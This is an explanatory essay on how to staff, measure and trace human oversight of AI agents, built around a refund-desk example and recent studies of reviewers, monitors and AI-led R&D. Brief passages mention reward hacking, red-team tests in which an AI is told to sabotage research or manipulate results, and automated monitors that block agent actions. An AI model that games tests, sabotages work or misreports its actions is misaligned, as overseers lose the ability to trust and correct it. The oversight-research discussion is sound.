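One way to prevent supervisors' mistakes is to remove the wrong options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Each of their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a problem occurred, such as a broken camera, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. When the video stopped ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

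A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six actions, four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the system always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. They then rated their own responsibility, and that of the AI system and its developer, on a seven-point scale.

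Participants with one available action were more accurate than each of the other groups, and faster. This isn't surprising, since their only way to go wrong was to do nothing. They also felt less responsible than each of the other groups. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences between having two, four and six actions, either in felt responsibility or in accuracy. A second option was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, and it was also enough to remove the gain in accuracy. (The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the three groups felt exactly the same.)

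The one-action group held themselves less responsible, but they didn't clearly hold the developer or the AI system more responsible. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. According to the abstract, neither did ratings of the AI system, although the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. At least in this experiment, people didn't treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among the parties.

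Faas and colleagues recognise that a designer who wants supervisors to feel responsible might give them a second option, whether or not it is useful. At the refund desk, that might mean a button marked "approve" next to one marked "approve and add note". Faas and colleagues say that if an AI system left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would be ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the person morally responsible. Their experiment included a pseudo-choice, because participants could always reject every action, but doing so couldn't save the drone. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

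Feeling responsible is also not the same as being responsible. The participants answered the questionnaire just after a crash that none of them could have prevented. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, nobody was responsible for failing to prevent it, because nobody had the causal power to do so. Yet participants who had been given a choice felt more responsible than those who had not. The opposite error is just as possible. A reviewer who has spent a year approving refunds without checking them may feel innocent. An employer that encourages a reviewer to feel responsible without giving them the power to affect outcomes is setting them up to be what some writers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

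The experiment is limited as evidence about real work because the participants weren't trained operators and no real drone or parcels were involved. Faas and colleagues also defend removing options that are plainly useless, and it's hard to see what a refund reviewer would lose if the screen no longer offered payment to an unverified account. They are less sure about cases where performance improves only when no meaningful choice remains, and they question whether the law should require human oversight there. A retailer whose reviewers have no meaningful choice could at least be honest about it and stop describing their clicks as decisions.

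### How much one person can supervise

A lone reviewer has 28.8 seconds per refund, which is far too little if a proper check takes two minutes. Checking 1,000 refunds would then take 2,000 minutes, or slightly more than four eight-hour shifts, even if people could work without pause. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The refund desk would need six reviewers to stay within that limit, but the 70% figure is only a rough guide here because the studies concerned people controlling automated systems rather than checking refunds.

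A retailer that hires one reviewer therefore leaves them able to check about a quarter of the proposals properly or all of them badly. In either case, the reviewer will lack epistemic access for many of the refunds they approve. The person who set the staffing level caused this, whether or not they realized it.

The calculation changes when agents run by themselves and need help only now and then. Robotics engineers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as an estimate of how many robots one user can effectively operate at once:

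Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is mental and hard to time, but this example uses minutes for simplicity. If an agent can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, so one supervisor can handle six agents. The supervisor helps one agent for 2 minutes, spends the next 10 on the other five, and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

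This schedule keeps the supervisor busy 100% of the time. To stay below 70%, they could supervise only four agents, which would occupy them for 8 minutes in every 12. Five would take 10 of the 12, or 83%.

Agents also have to wait for attention, and Cummings and Mitchell revise the formula to include this:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 3 minutes for the supervisor, the result is 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original number. Agents wait in a queue because a person can work on only one complex problem at a time, and they also wait when the supervisor hasn't noticed a problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of one operator supervising four military drones, including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of unnoticed problems. In a highly automated version, which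 should have kept queues short, the prediction still fell by 36%. More automation doesn't necessarily solve this, because people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded.

Switching between agents also takes effort. Olsen and Goodrich point out that with each extra robot, the person has more to remember about what every machine is doing and which commands apply. Interaction time therefore grows with the number of machines. If having six agents raises it from 2 minutes to 3, the original formula gives (10 + 3) / 3, or a little over four agents, so six is too many.

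An operator's average workload doesn't show how often several alarms will arrive at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates from single-robot measurements that an operator with ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These averages seem manageable, but the paper notes that they don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits. If the robots needed help at unrelated times, two or more would need it at once only about 4% of the time, even at the 30.8% workload.

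AI agents that share a model and a data source won't fail independently. When the courier's tracking system goes down, every refund agent may ask for help in the same minute. The retailer can either hire enough people to answer them all at once or make the agents wait in a queue. *Reverse to Advance* proposes but does not test such a queue for its robots, in which only the robot that needs help pauses. Waiting is tolerable for refunds because a late payment does less harm than a wrong one.

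Neglect time is also harder to measure for a refund agent than for a simple robot. In one of Olsen and Goodrich's examples, a robot drives until it meets an obstacle and then stops, so the user can see that it needs help. A refund agent that has misread a rule keeps issuing refunds at its usual speed. At 1,000 requests in eight hours, it handles about 21 in 10 minutes. The manager has to set the neglect time by deciding how many wrong refunds the shop can accept before somebody checks. Apparent progress doesn't show that the agent is working correctly, and Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about a robot that speeds towards its target and into a dead end.

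### Attention when the agent is nearly always right

A reviewer with enough time and a good screen may still not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. Loss of vigilance is the fading of attention during long periods of monitoring. The two often occur together, but an alert reviewer may still trust the agent too much, and a sceptical one may still lose focus.

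Reliable agents make both problems worse. If the refund agent is wrong in 5 cases out of 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 995 times and, on an ordinary day, will see no reason to stop. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and that a long stretch without bad consequences can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Baum and colleagues note that anomalies also become familiar. After forty blurred photographs from honest customers, the reviewer no longer finds them suspicious.

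*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research that reports similar patterns in medicine, journalism, office work and defence. Fluent, confident output encourages people to approve it without checking. Frequent warnings lead to "alert fatigue", in which staff stop responding even to the important ones. Detailed explanations can backfire, because an overloaded doctor may take shortcuts when given more to read. People can also reject an accurate system after seeing it make one mistake. Because the paper is a review with no new experiments, it is better evidence that these problems recur across fields than of how large they are. It still gives the retailer a reason not to assume that another warning on the review screen will help.

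Changing the order of work may be more promising. Sterz and colleagues describe having people see the AI system's answer only after forming their own. The refund reviewer would read the customer's message and the order record, choose to pay or refuse, and only then see the agent's proposal. This is meant to stop the proposal from influencing which facts the reviewer notices. A related method makes people think about a case for some time before deciding, which partly counters the influence of the system's answer but makes the system less popular with its users. Both methods take time that a reviewer with 28.8 seconds doesn't have, so the retailer might use them only for large refunds. Training people on examples of the system's errors can also help them recognise such errors later.

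Whether human oversight works seems to depend heavily on the task and the working conditions. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people identified errors by automated systems. They also report critics' complaints that measures to improve oversight have had inconsistent effects, and that organisations often introduce AI systems to outdo human experts and then appoint those same experts to catch the systems' mistakes. A deployer therefore has reason to test its own reviewers before relying on them.

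Blame for a lapse depends on the kind of lapse. Sterz and colleagues say that learned carelessness could be a problem of self-control or of intentions that no longer fit the role, and they don't choose between the two. On their account, a reviewer who has lost self-control fails a condition of responsibility, while one who has stopped caring is still responsible. Comparing the reviewer with colleagues can help tell these cases apart. If nearly everyone who does the job loses focus by mid-afternoon, the fault lies with the job and whoever designed it. If the others stay attentive and this reviewer was watching a film, the reviewer has a much weaker excuse. A reviewer who notices their own attention failing may also be responsible for not telling anyone.

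### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

Software companies have already faced this problem on a large scale. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues traditionally review before the changes are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

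The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less substantive. He and colleagues count a review as substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and the share of pull requests with such a review fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume gives about 1.7 times as many pull requests with substantive reviews as before, which is close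 to the growth in the number of reviewers. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the work beyond that capacity went through without it. By the same rough arithmetic, about nine times as many pull requests went through with no human review at all.

The decline in human review affected the whole queue, and He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those that the company labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. These pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

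He and colleagues could not tell whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading, so this isn't direct evidence of automation bias either. The measured quality of the code didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-authored changes with bug fixes than with new features. The missing reviews may have been mostly unnecessary, or the damage may be slow to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and are a weak guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The study also covers a single company, unusually keen on AI, and didn't randomly assign developers to use the tools.

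Research on publicly shared software has produced mixed results about how people review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 collections of code from organisations working on AI and found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Studies also disagree about how much review work AI-written code creates. A study by He and colleagues found no change in the number of review rounds, whereas *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an analysis of 278,790 review conversations,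 which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

Human attention remains scarce even when AI does the reviewing. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by volume. 89% of respondents reported checking whether automated reviewers' comments were valid, but a quarter also used AI to decide which changes most deserved human attention.

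He and colleagues advise companies to plan for review capacity as carefully as for output, to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Deciding this in advance would also make responsibility clearer at the refund desk. If the manager decides that refunds under £20 need no human check, the manager answers for that decision when a bad £15 refund goes out. If the manager instead sends all 1,000 proposals to one employee, the log will contain a human approval for every refund, including hundreds the employee had no time to read.

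## How the performance of each party is measured

The retailer can use a log of one agent proposal and one human approval for every refund to work out how well the pair did, but it learns much less about either of them. A day of correct refunds may mean that the agent got everything right while the reviewer paid no attention, or that a mediocre agent had a very good reviewer. Economists found this problem in human teams, but only half of their account applies to an AI agent.

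### Metering a team

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks together. The total weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much each man contributed. Each also has a reason to work less hard, because he enjoys all of his own rest while his partner shares the loss from the work not done. Alchian and Demsetz propose a monitor who measures each member's input by watching the work, and who can change a member's terms or replace them. Because the monitor might also slack off, they propose that the monitor keep whatever money remains after paying everyone else, so that careless monitoring reduces the monitor's own income.

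Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that if nobody can observe individual effort, and the members of a team divide everything they produce among themselves, no way of dividing it will lead them all to work as hard as would be best for the group. Suppose two refund reviewers split equally every pound that their checking saves. One more check would save £10 and take effort that the reviewer values at £7. The check is worth doing, but the reviewer who does it receives only £5, so they skip it. With ten reviewers, the share falls to £1. Holmström's remedy is an outsider who can hold money back from the team without having to watch anyone, for instance by paying a bonus only if the total reaches a target.

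The information problem is almost the same with an AI agent, since the final refund decisions don't show who got them right. The incentive problem doesn't carry over, because the agent has no wage and no desire for easier work. An AI system can still do something that resembles slacking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the intended task, among the reasons why AI systems might make more errors than people. The remedy for reward hacking is better training or a better test, and a bonus would have no effect.

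The reviewer is the one who gains from slacking, and a good agent makes slacking safer. A Holmström-style bonus wouldn't help much. If the manager pays the reviewer extra whenever the desk makes fewer than 40 mistakes in a day, a better model from the provider may let the reviewer collect the bonus without doing any work.

The agent's performance is also much easier to measure than the person's. Chan and colleagues, who want to track how far AI companies are automating their own research and development, note that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate work, and that companies can monitor agents continuously in a way that would be impractical or socially unacceptable with staff. The retailer can also rerun its agent on last month's requests with nobody reviewing, and count the mistakes. It can't test the reviewer this way, because the reviewer will remember some of the cases and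 will probably try harder during a test.

### What the reviewer adds

Suppose the agent decides 95% of the 1,000 daily requests correctly, as judged by an auditor who has the complete file and doesn't know who made each decision. The reviewer's catch rate (the share of the agent's errors that they correct) is 60%. Their false-rejection rate (the share of the agent's correct decisions that they overturn) is 2%. The table shows the results for a day's requests, and what they would be if the provider supplied a better agent and the reviewer's rates stayed the same.

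| | Agent right in 95% of cases | Agent right in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 19 | 19.8 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 23.8 |
| Accuracy after review | 96.1% | 97.6% |

With the weaker agent, the reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 19, so review raises accuracy from 95% to 96.1%. With the better agent, the same reviewer removes 6 errors and adds about 20, which lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.6%. A manager who looks only at the final results would see accuracy rise from 96.1% to 97.6% after the upgrade and might credit the reviewer, even though the reviewer now adds almost 14 more mistakes a day than they remove.

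A little algebra gives the point at which review stops helping. Call the agent's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false-rejection rate f. The error rate after review consists of the errors that the reviewer misses plus the new ones that the reviewer makes:

Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if the reviewer corrects more than they spoil, so that ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the break-even error rate:

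e = f / (c + f) = 0.02 / (0.60 + 0.02) = 3.2%

Below an error rate of 3.2%, the shop would make fewer mistakes without this reviewer. The formula also implies that when an agent is nearly always right, training a reviewer to reject less correct work helps more than training them to catch more errors. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% lowers the break-even point only from 3.2% to 2.2%. Cutting the false-rejection rate from 2% to 0.5% instead lowers it to 0.8%, which makes the reviewer useful again with the better agent.

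The calculation generously assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the agent improves. The remaining errors may be the subtle ones, and the reviewer gets less practice at finding errors. If the catch rate halves to 30%, the break-even point rises to about 6.3%, and review would do harm even with the original agent.

Some of the 50 errors may come from the manager's rules, such as the missing ban on returning sale items. If 15 of them do, the agent applied the rules it was given correctly in 96.5% of cases. A better model won't remove those 15 errors, and may apply the faulty rules more consistently. The auditor therefore has to judge each case twice, once against the rules and once against what the customer was owed.

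### When mistakes differ in cost

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose instead that correcting one of the agent's errors saves an amount S, and overturning one of its correct decisions costs an amount L. Review then pays off only if ecS is greater than (1 − e)fL, and the break-even error rate becomes:

e = fL / (cS + fL)

If a correction saves £50 on average and a wrongful rejection costs £10 in staff time and an apology, the break-even rate falls to about 0.7%. The reviewer is then worth having even with the better agent, since correcting 6 errors saves £300 a day and the wrongful rejections cost £198. If the two amounts are swapped, the break-even rate rises to 14.3%. The original agent would then do better without the reviewer, whose corrections would save £300 a day but whose wrongful rejections would cost £950.

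At two minutes a request and £15 an hour, the reviewer's time costs £500 a day. If each correction saves £50, reviewing the original agent's work saves £1,310 a day before wages and £810 after them. Reviewing the better agent's work saves only £102 before wages, so the shop loses £398 a day on review.

The retailer can also check only some of the cases. Suppose the better agent makes 8 of its 10 daily errors in the 200 cases where it proposes to refuse a refund. Its error rate there is 4%, just above the original break-even point, compared with 0.25% among the 800 proposed approvals. If the reviewer reads only the refusals, they correct about 4.8 errors and introduce about 3.8. Overall accuracy rises slightly, to 99.1%, and the reading takes less than seven hours. There is also a moral reason to check the refusals first. The shop can absorb a wrongful payment, but a wrongful refusal leaves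 a customer without money they are owed, and the customer may not complain.

A manager measuring a reviewer's performance needs separate catch rates for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A reviewer might catch nearly every wrongful approval but hardly any wrongful refusals, and an average catch rate of 60% would hide the difference.

### Person alone, AI alone, both together

These calculations show what the reviewer adds to the agent, but not what the agent adds to the reviewer, who might have done better without seeing a proposal. To measure that, the retailer has to compare people deciding alone, the agent deciding alone, and the two working together. It could divide 3,000 old requests at random among these conditions and have the auditor judge every decision without knowing which condition it came from. If people alone reach 97%, the agent alone 95% and the pair 96.1%, then the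 reviewer improves on the agent's decisions but does worse than they would without the agent.

Chan and colleagues recommend this three-way comparison for AI research tasks. They want the experimenter to fix in advance how the person and the system interact, for example whether the person may only review the output or may also redirect the work and take over parts of it. If a team in which the person mainly oversees the system beats the AI system alone, oversight is still improving the work. If the person and the system mostly work on separate parts of the task, a better joint score doesn't show whether oversight helped. Chan and colleagues also warn that people differ in skill and perform less consistently than software, so experimenters need to report how expert the participants were.

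The largest body of evidence of this kind is already dated. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) on Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64. So AI usually helped people, but in many of these experiments it would have been best to let the AI system decide.

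The average combines gains and losses. Combining people with an AI system produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone where the people were better, but a loss of 0.54 against the system alone where the system was better. In one experiment, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the system 73%, but together they reached 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject can tell when to overrule the system, whereas people who are close to guessing overrule it at random. In the terms used above, the second group's false-rejection rate is too high for its catch rate.

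Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better on creating content than on making decisions, though only about a tenth of their comparisons involved creation, and the gain on those tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the AI systems in these experiments were narrow classifiers or early language models, so the effect sizes don't show how well a person and a current agent perform together. But the break-even formula would predict the same pattern for any generation of systems.

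More recent comparisons come largely from AI companies and tend to be less complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment on 129 moments when a researcher working with the company's AI system, Claude, took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It favored the model's step 51% of the time for the model available in November 2025 and 64% of the time for one from April 2026.

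Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like test of judgment, because it chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong. Testing the refund agent only on cases the reviewer had already got wrong would have the same problem. The numbers can still track improvement from one model to the next, which is what Anthropic uses them for.

In another of Anthropic's examples, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric beforehand, which suggests that much of the performance can depend on work done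 before the measured period. The experiment didn't test researchers and agents working together, so it is unclear whether a researcher who reviewed the agents' plans would have improved the result or slowed it down.

### Planted errors and overturned decisions

To measure a catch rate directly, the manager needs to know how many errors there were to catch. Auditing every decision would reveal that number, but would take as much work as doing the reviewer's job again. Planting errors takes less work. The manager slips proposals known to be wrong into the reviewer's queue, blocks any payment on them, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

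If the reviewer rejects 60 out of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. With 20 planted errors, the margin is over 20 points either way, too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. A retailer that plants five errors each working day would need a month to get a useful estimate.

Planted errors also help to estimate how many real errors the agent made. If the reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and correctly rejects 30 real ones, there were probably about 30 / 0.60 = 50 real errors in the queue. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If a manager plants obvious errors, such as a £9,000 refund for a kettle, the catch rate will be too high and the manager will underestimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. It helps to plant copies of mistakes the agent has made. The frequency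 of planted errors also matters, because a reviewer who meets one every ten minutes will be more alert than one who meets a real error once a day.

Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding version for AI companies, which they call oversight red-teaming. The company instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results, and records the percentage of attempts that its oversight catches. The attempts have to take place in a sealed-off copy of the company's working environment to prevent real damage, and the copy may not be realistic enough. The result measures how well the oversight catches sabotage, but provides no evidence about whether the system would attempt any unprompted. Chan and colleagues also expect that companies with high detection rates may publish selectively to advertise their oversight.

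Past failures can serve the same purpose as planted ones. Anthropic reports that it ran its automated code reviewer, a version of Claude, over earlier changes to its software. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public chat service before they reached users. This is an impressive addition to what the engineers caught, since they had missed these bugs. But as the refund desk example shows, the rate of false alarms matters too. A reviewer that finds a third of the serious bugs but also objects to one in ten sound changes might slow the engineers down more than it helps them.

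Many organisations measure supervision more simply, by counting how often people overturn the system's decisions. The count is easy to get, because the software records it, but it is also easy to misread. In the original refund example, the agent made 50 errors. The reviewer overturned 30 of them, along with 19 correct decisions, for a total of 49. A manager comparing 49 with 50 would conclude that the reviewer had missed one error, when 20 had gone through.

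A fall in the count is no easier to interpret. With the better agent, the reviewer overturns about 26 decisions a day instead of 49, and the desk's accuracy goes up. But the count would fall to the same 26 if the agent stayed as it was and the reviewer began to lose interest, with the catch rate dropping to 33% and the false-rejection rate to 1%. Accuracy would then fall to about 95.7%. Even a count of zero could mean either that the agent is making no errors or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

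Anthropic says there is clear evidence that Claude writes code that works, because the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the tasks that Anthropic classed as most open-ended, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Better code very likely explains at least part of this rise. But staff were also merging far more code than before, and engineers with less time to read code will make fewer corrections. Planting bugs, or later auditing the sessions in which staff didn't intervene, would help to separate the two explanations.

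### Crediting work by degree of supervision

Catch rates suit work where every case has a right answer. In long research and software development projects, it can be hard to say even what the AI system did. One option is to count what it wrote. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This measures authorship but leaves out the engineer's work in choosing the problem, describing the goal and reading the result.

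Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how much AI R&D is performed by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. To measure the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop.

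At AL3, the AI system "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. None of the work measured had reached AL5.

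The figures of 80% of the code and 26% of the work differ partly because they have different dates and cover different things, but mostly because the first measures how much code Claude wrote and the second measures how much work it led. In AL3 work, Claude may write every line while an engineer decides what to build and how. A line count credits Claude with all of that code, but the index doesn't count Claude as leading until the engineer is less involved.

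To produce the index, Anthropic's own models rated the company's work using its internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. A simple check would be to have people outside the company rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings, and to publish how often the two sets of ratings agree.

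Even a perfect rating of the share of work would depend on how the rater divides a project into tasks and how much each one counts. If a team spends a morning choosing an experiment and Claude then carries out twenty small steps, the choice might count as one task in twenty-one or as half of the project. The levels also describe how the person and the system divided the work, not how well either did their part. A refund agent that handles each request from general rules, while an employee approves the results, is roughly at AL4. It would stay there even if the employee's catch rate fell from 60% to zero, although the shop's refunds would then be effectively fully automated.

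In the same month, OpenAI announced in a post called "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A success rate for these tasks therefore includes many joint successes, and it is still unclear who deserves the credit for them, because an intervention could be a one-word hint or a rescue. The successes without intervention don't prove that nobody was needed either, unless somebody checked them afterwards as carefully as the others.

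Anthropic also measures oversight. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and an automated monitor examined every action before the agent could take it. The monitor analysed over a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the records afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

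The share of actions checked, 100%, measures coverage. The number of blocks is a count of overturned actions, and it is ambiguous in the same way as at the refund desk, since a low number could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. People see only 50 cases a week, about one in every 2,000 of those flagged, so the quality of human oversight depends heavily on how well automated systems rank the flagged cases. A test with planted misbehaviour would show how many serious cases reach a person.

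Chan and colleagues focus on something such figures leave out, the "oversight gap" between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can narrow the gap, for example by giving researchers more time to check the work. It can also widen the gap if the system produces more work to check, or if researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

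Several of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose track whether supervision is present. A company could record how researchers spend their time, survey how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, and list which actions agents may take without approval. They consider these the most feasible places to start. The metric that comes closest to measuring whether supervision works is the share of AI-generated outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each output received. They think this would take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend, because the company has to label its outputs and follow them over time.

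Defect counts would also need careful reading, because sensible engineers look hardest at the riskiest changes. Closely supervised work might therefore show more defects than unchecked work, even if the supervision was excellent. People also find more defects where they look for them. Random assignment would fix the first problem. If the company randomly chose some low-risk changes for a full review and gave the others a lighter one, a later audit of both groups could show what the extra review had achieved.

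### Output and results

A team can produce much more without achieving much more. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied this in software development, and MIT Sloan reported their findings in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly. At the top of that range, developers did over twice as much coding per release than without AI.

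It is unclear from the figures where the extra work went. Some of it may have been waiting for a reviewer, and some may have improved existing products without leading to a new release. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since the number of people looking for software doesn't grow just because developers write more of it. Still, an employer that rewarded staff or bought AI tools on the basis of coding activity would have overestimated the benefit several times over.

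The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In March 2026, it polled 130 members of its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. One of its examples comes closer to measuring results, because it includes a fall in errors that users would notice as well as a count of output. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

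Self-reports are also weak evidence because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and studies their effects, criticised the use of a staff survey in a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR said that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and that its earlier research had found calibration difficult in surveys of this kind. A refund reviewer would have the same trouble estimating how much faster the agent makes them, because they would have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it.

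For a company that develops AI, the result that matters is how fast its systems improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate how much AI was speeding this up, with unusual access to the company's internal evidence. A commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its central conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to R&D probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is much less than eight times the code or four times the self-reported output. The three figures needn't agree, because they cover different periods and quantities and progress also depends on computing power, but they do suggest that engineers' output can be a very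 misleading measure of a project's progress.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have an independent judgment that they can't fully check, which is still better than a company's rating of itself. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor metrics such as the automation index.

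## How contributions to an outcome are traced and calculated

Catch rates measure a reviewer's performance over hundreds of refunds, but they can't explain an individual decision. Suppose a customer complains about a refusal from three weeks ago and turns out to be right. To work out what the agent, the reviewer and the manager each contributed, the retailer has to reconstruct the decision and find where it went wrong. Some researchers also try to calculate each party's share.

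### What a log has to record

A log with one proposal and one decision per request records who clicked and when, but an investigator needs more information to judge the agent and the people around it.

| Item in the log | At the refund desk | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The version of the refund rules that the agent received that day | Whether the fault lay in the rules or in how the agent applied them |
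| Authority | The reviewer's spending limit, and what happened after a rejection | Whether the reviewer could have changed the result |
| Information shown | A copy of the review screen as it looked at the time | What the reviewer could have known |
| Action | The records the agent opened and the commands it sent | What the agent did, whatever it reported |
| Approval | Who approved or rejected what, and any changes they made | Which decision the person made |
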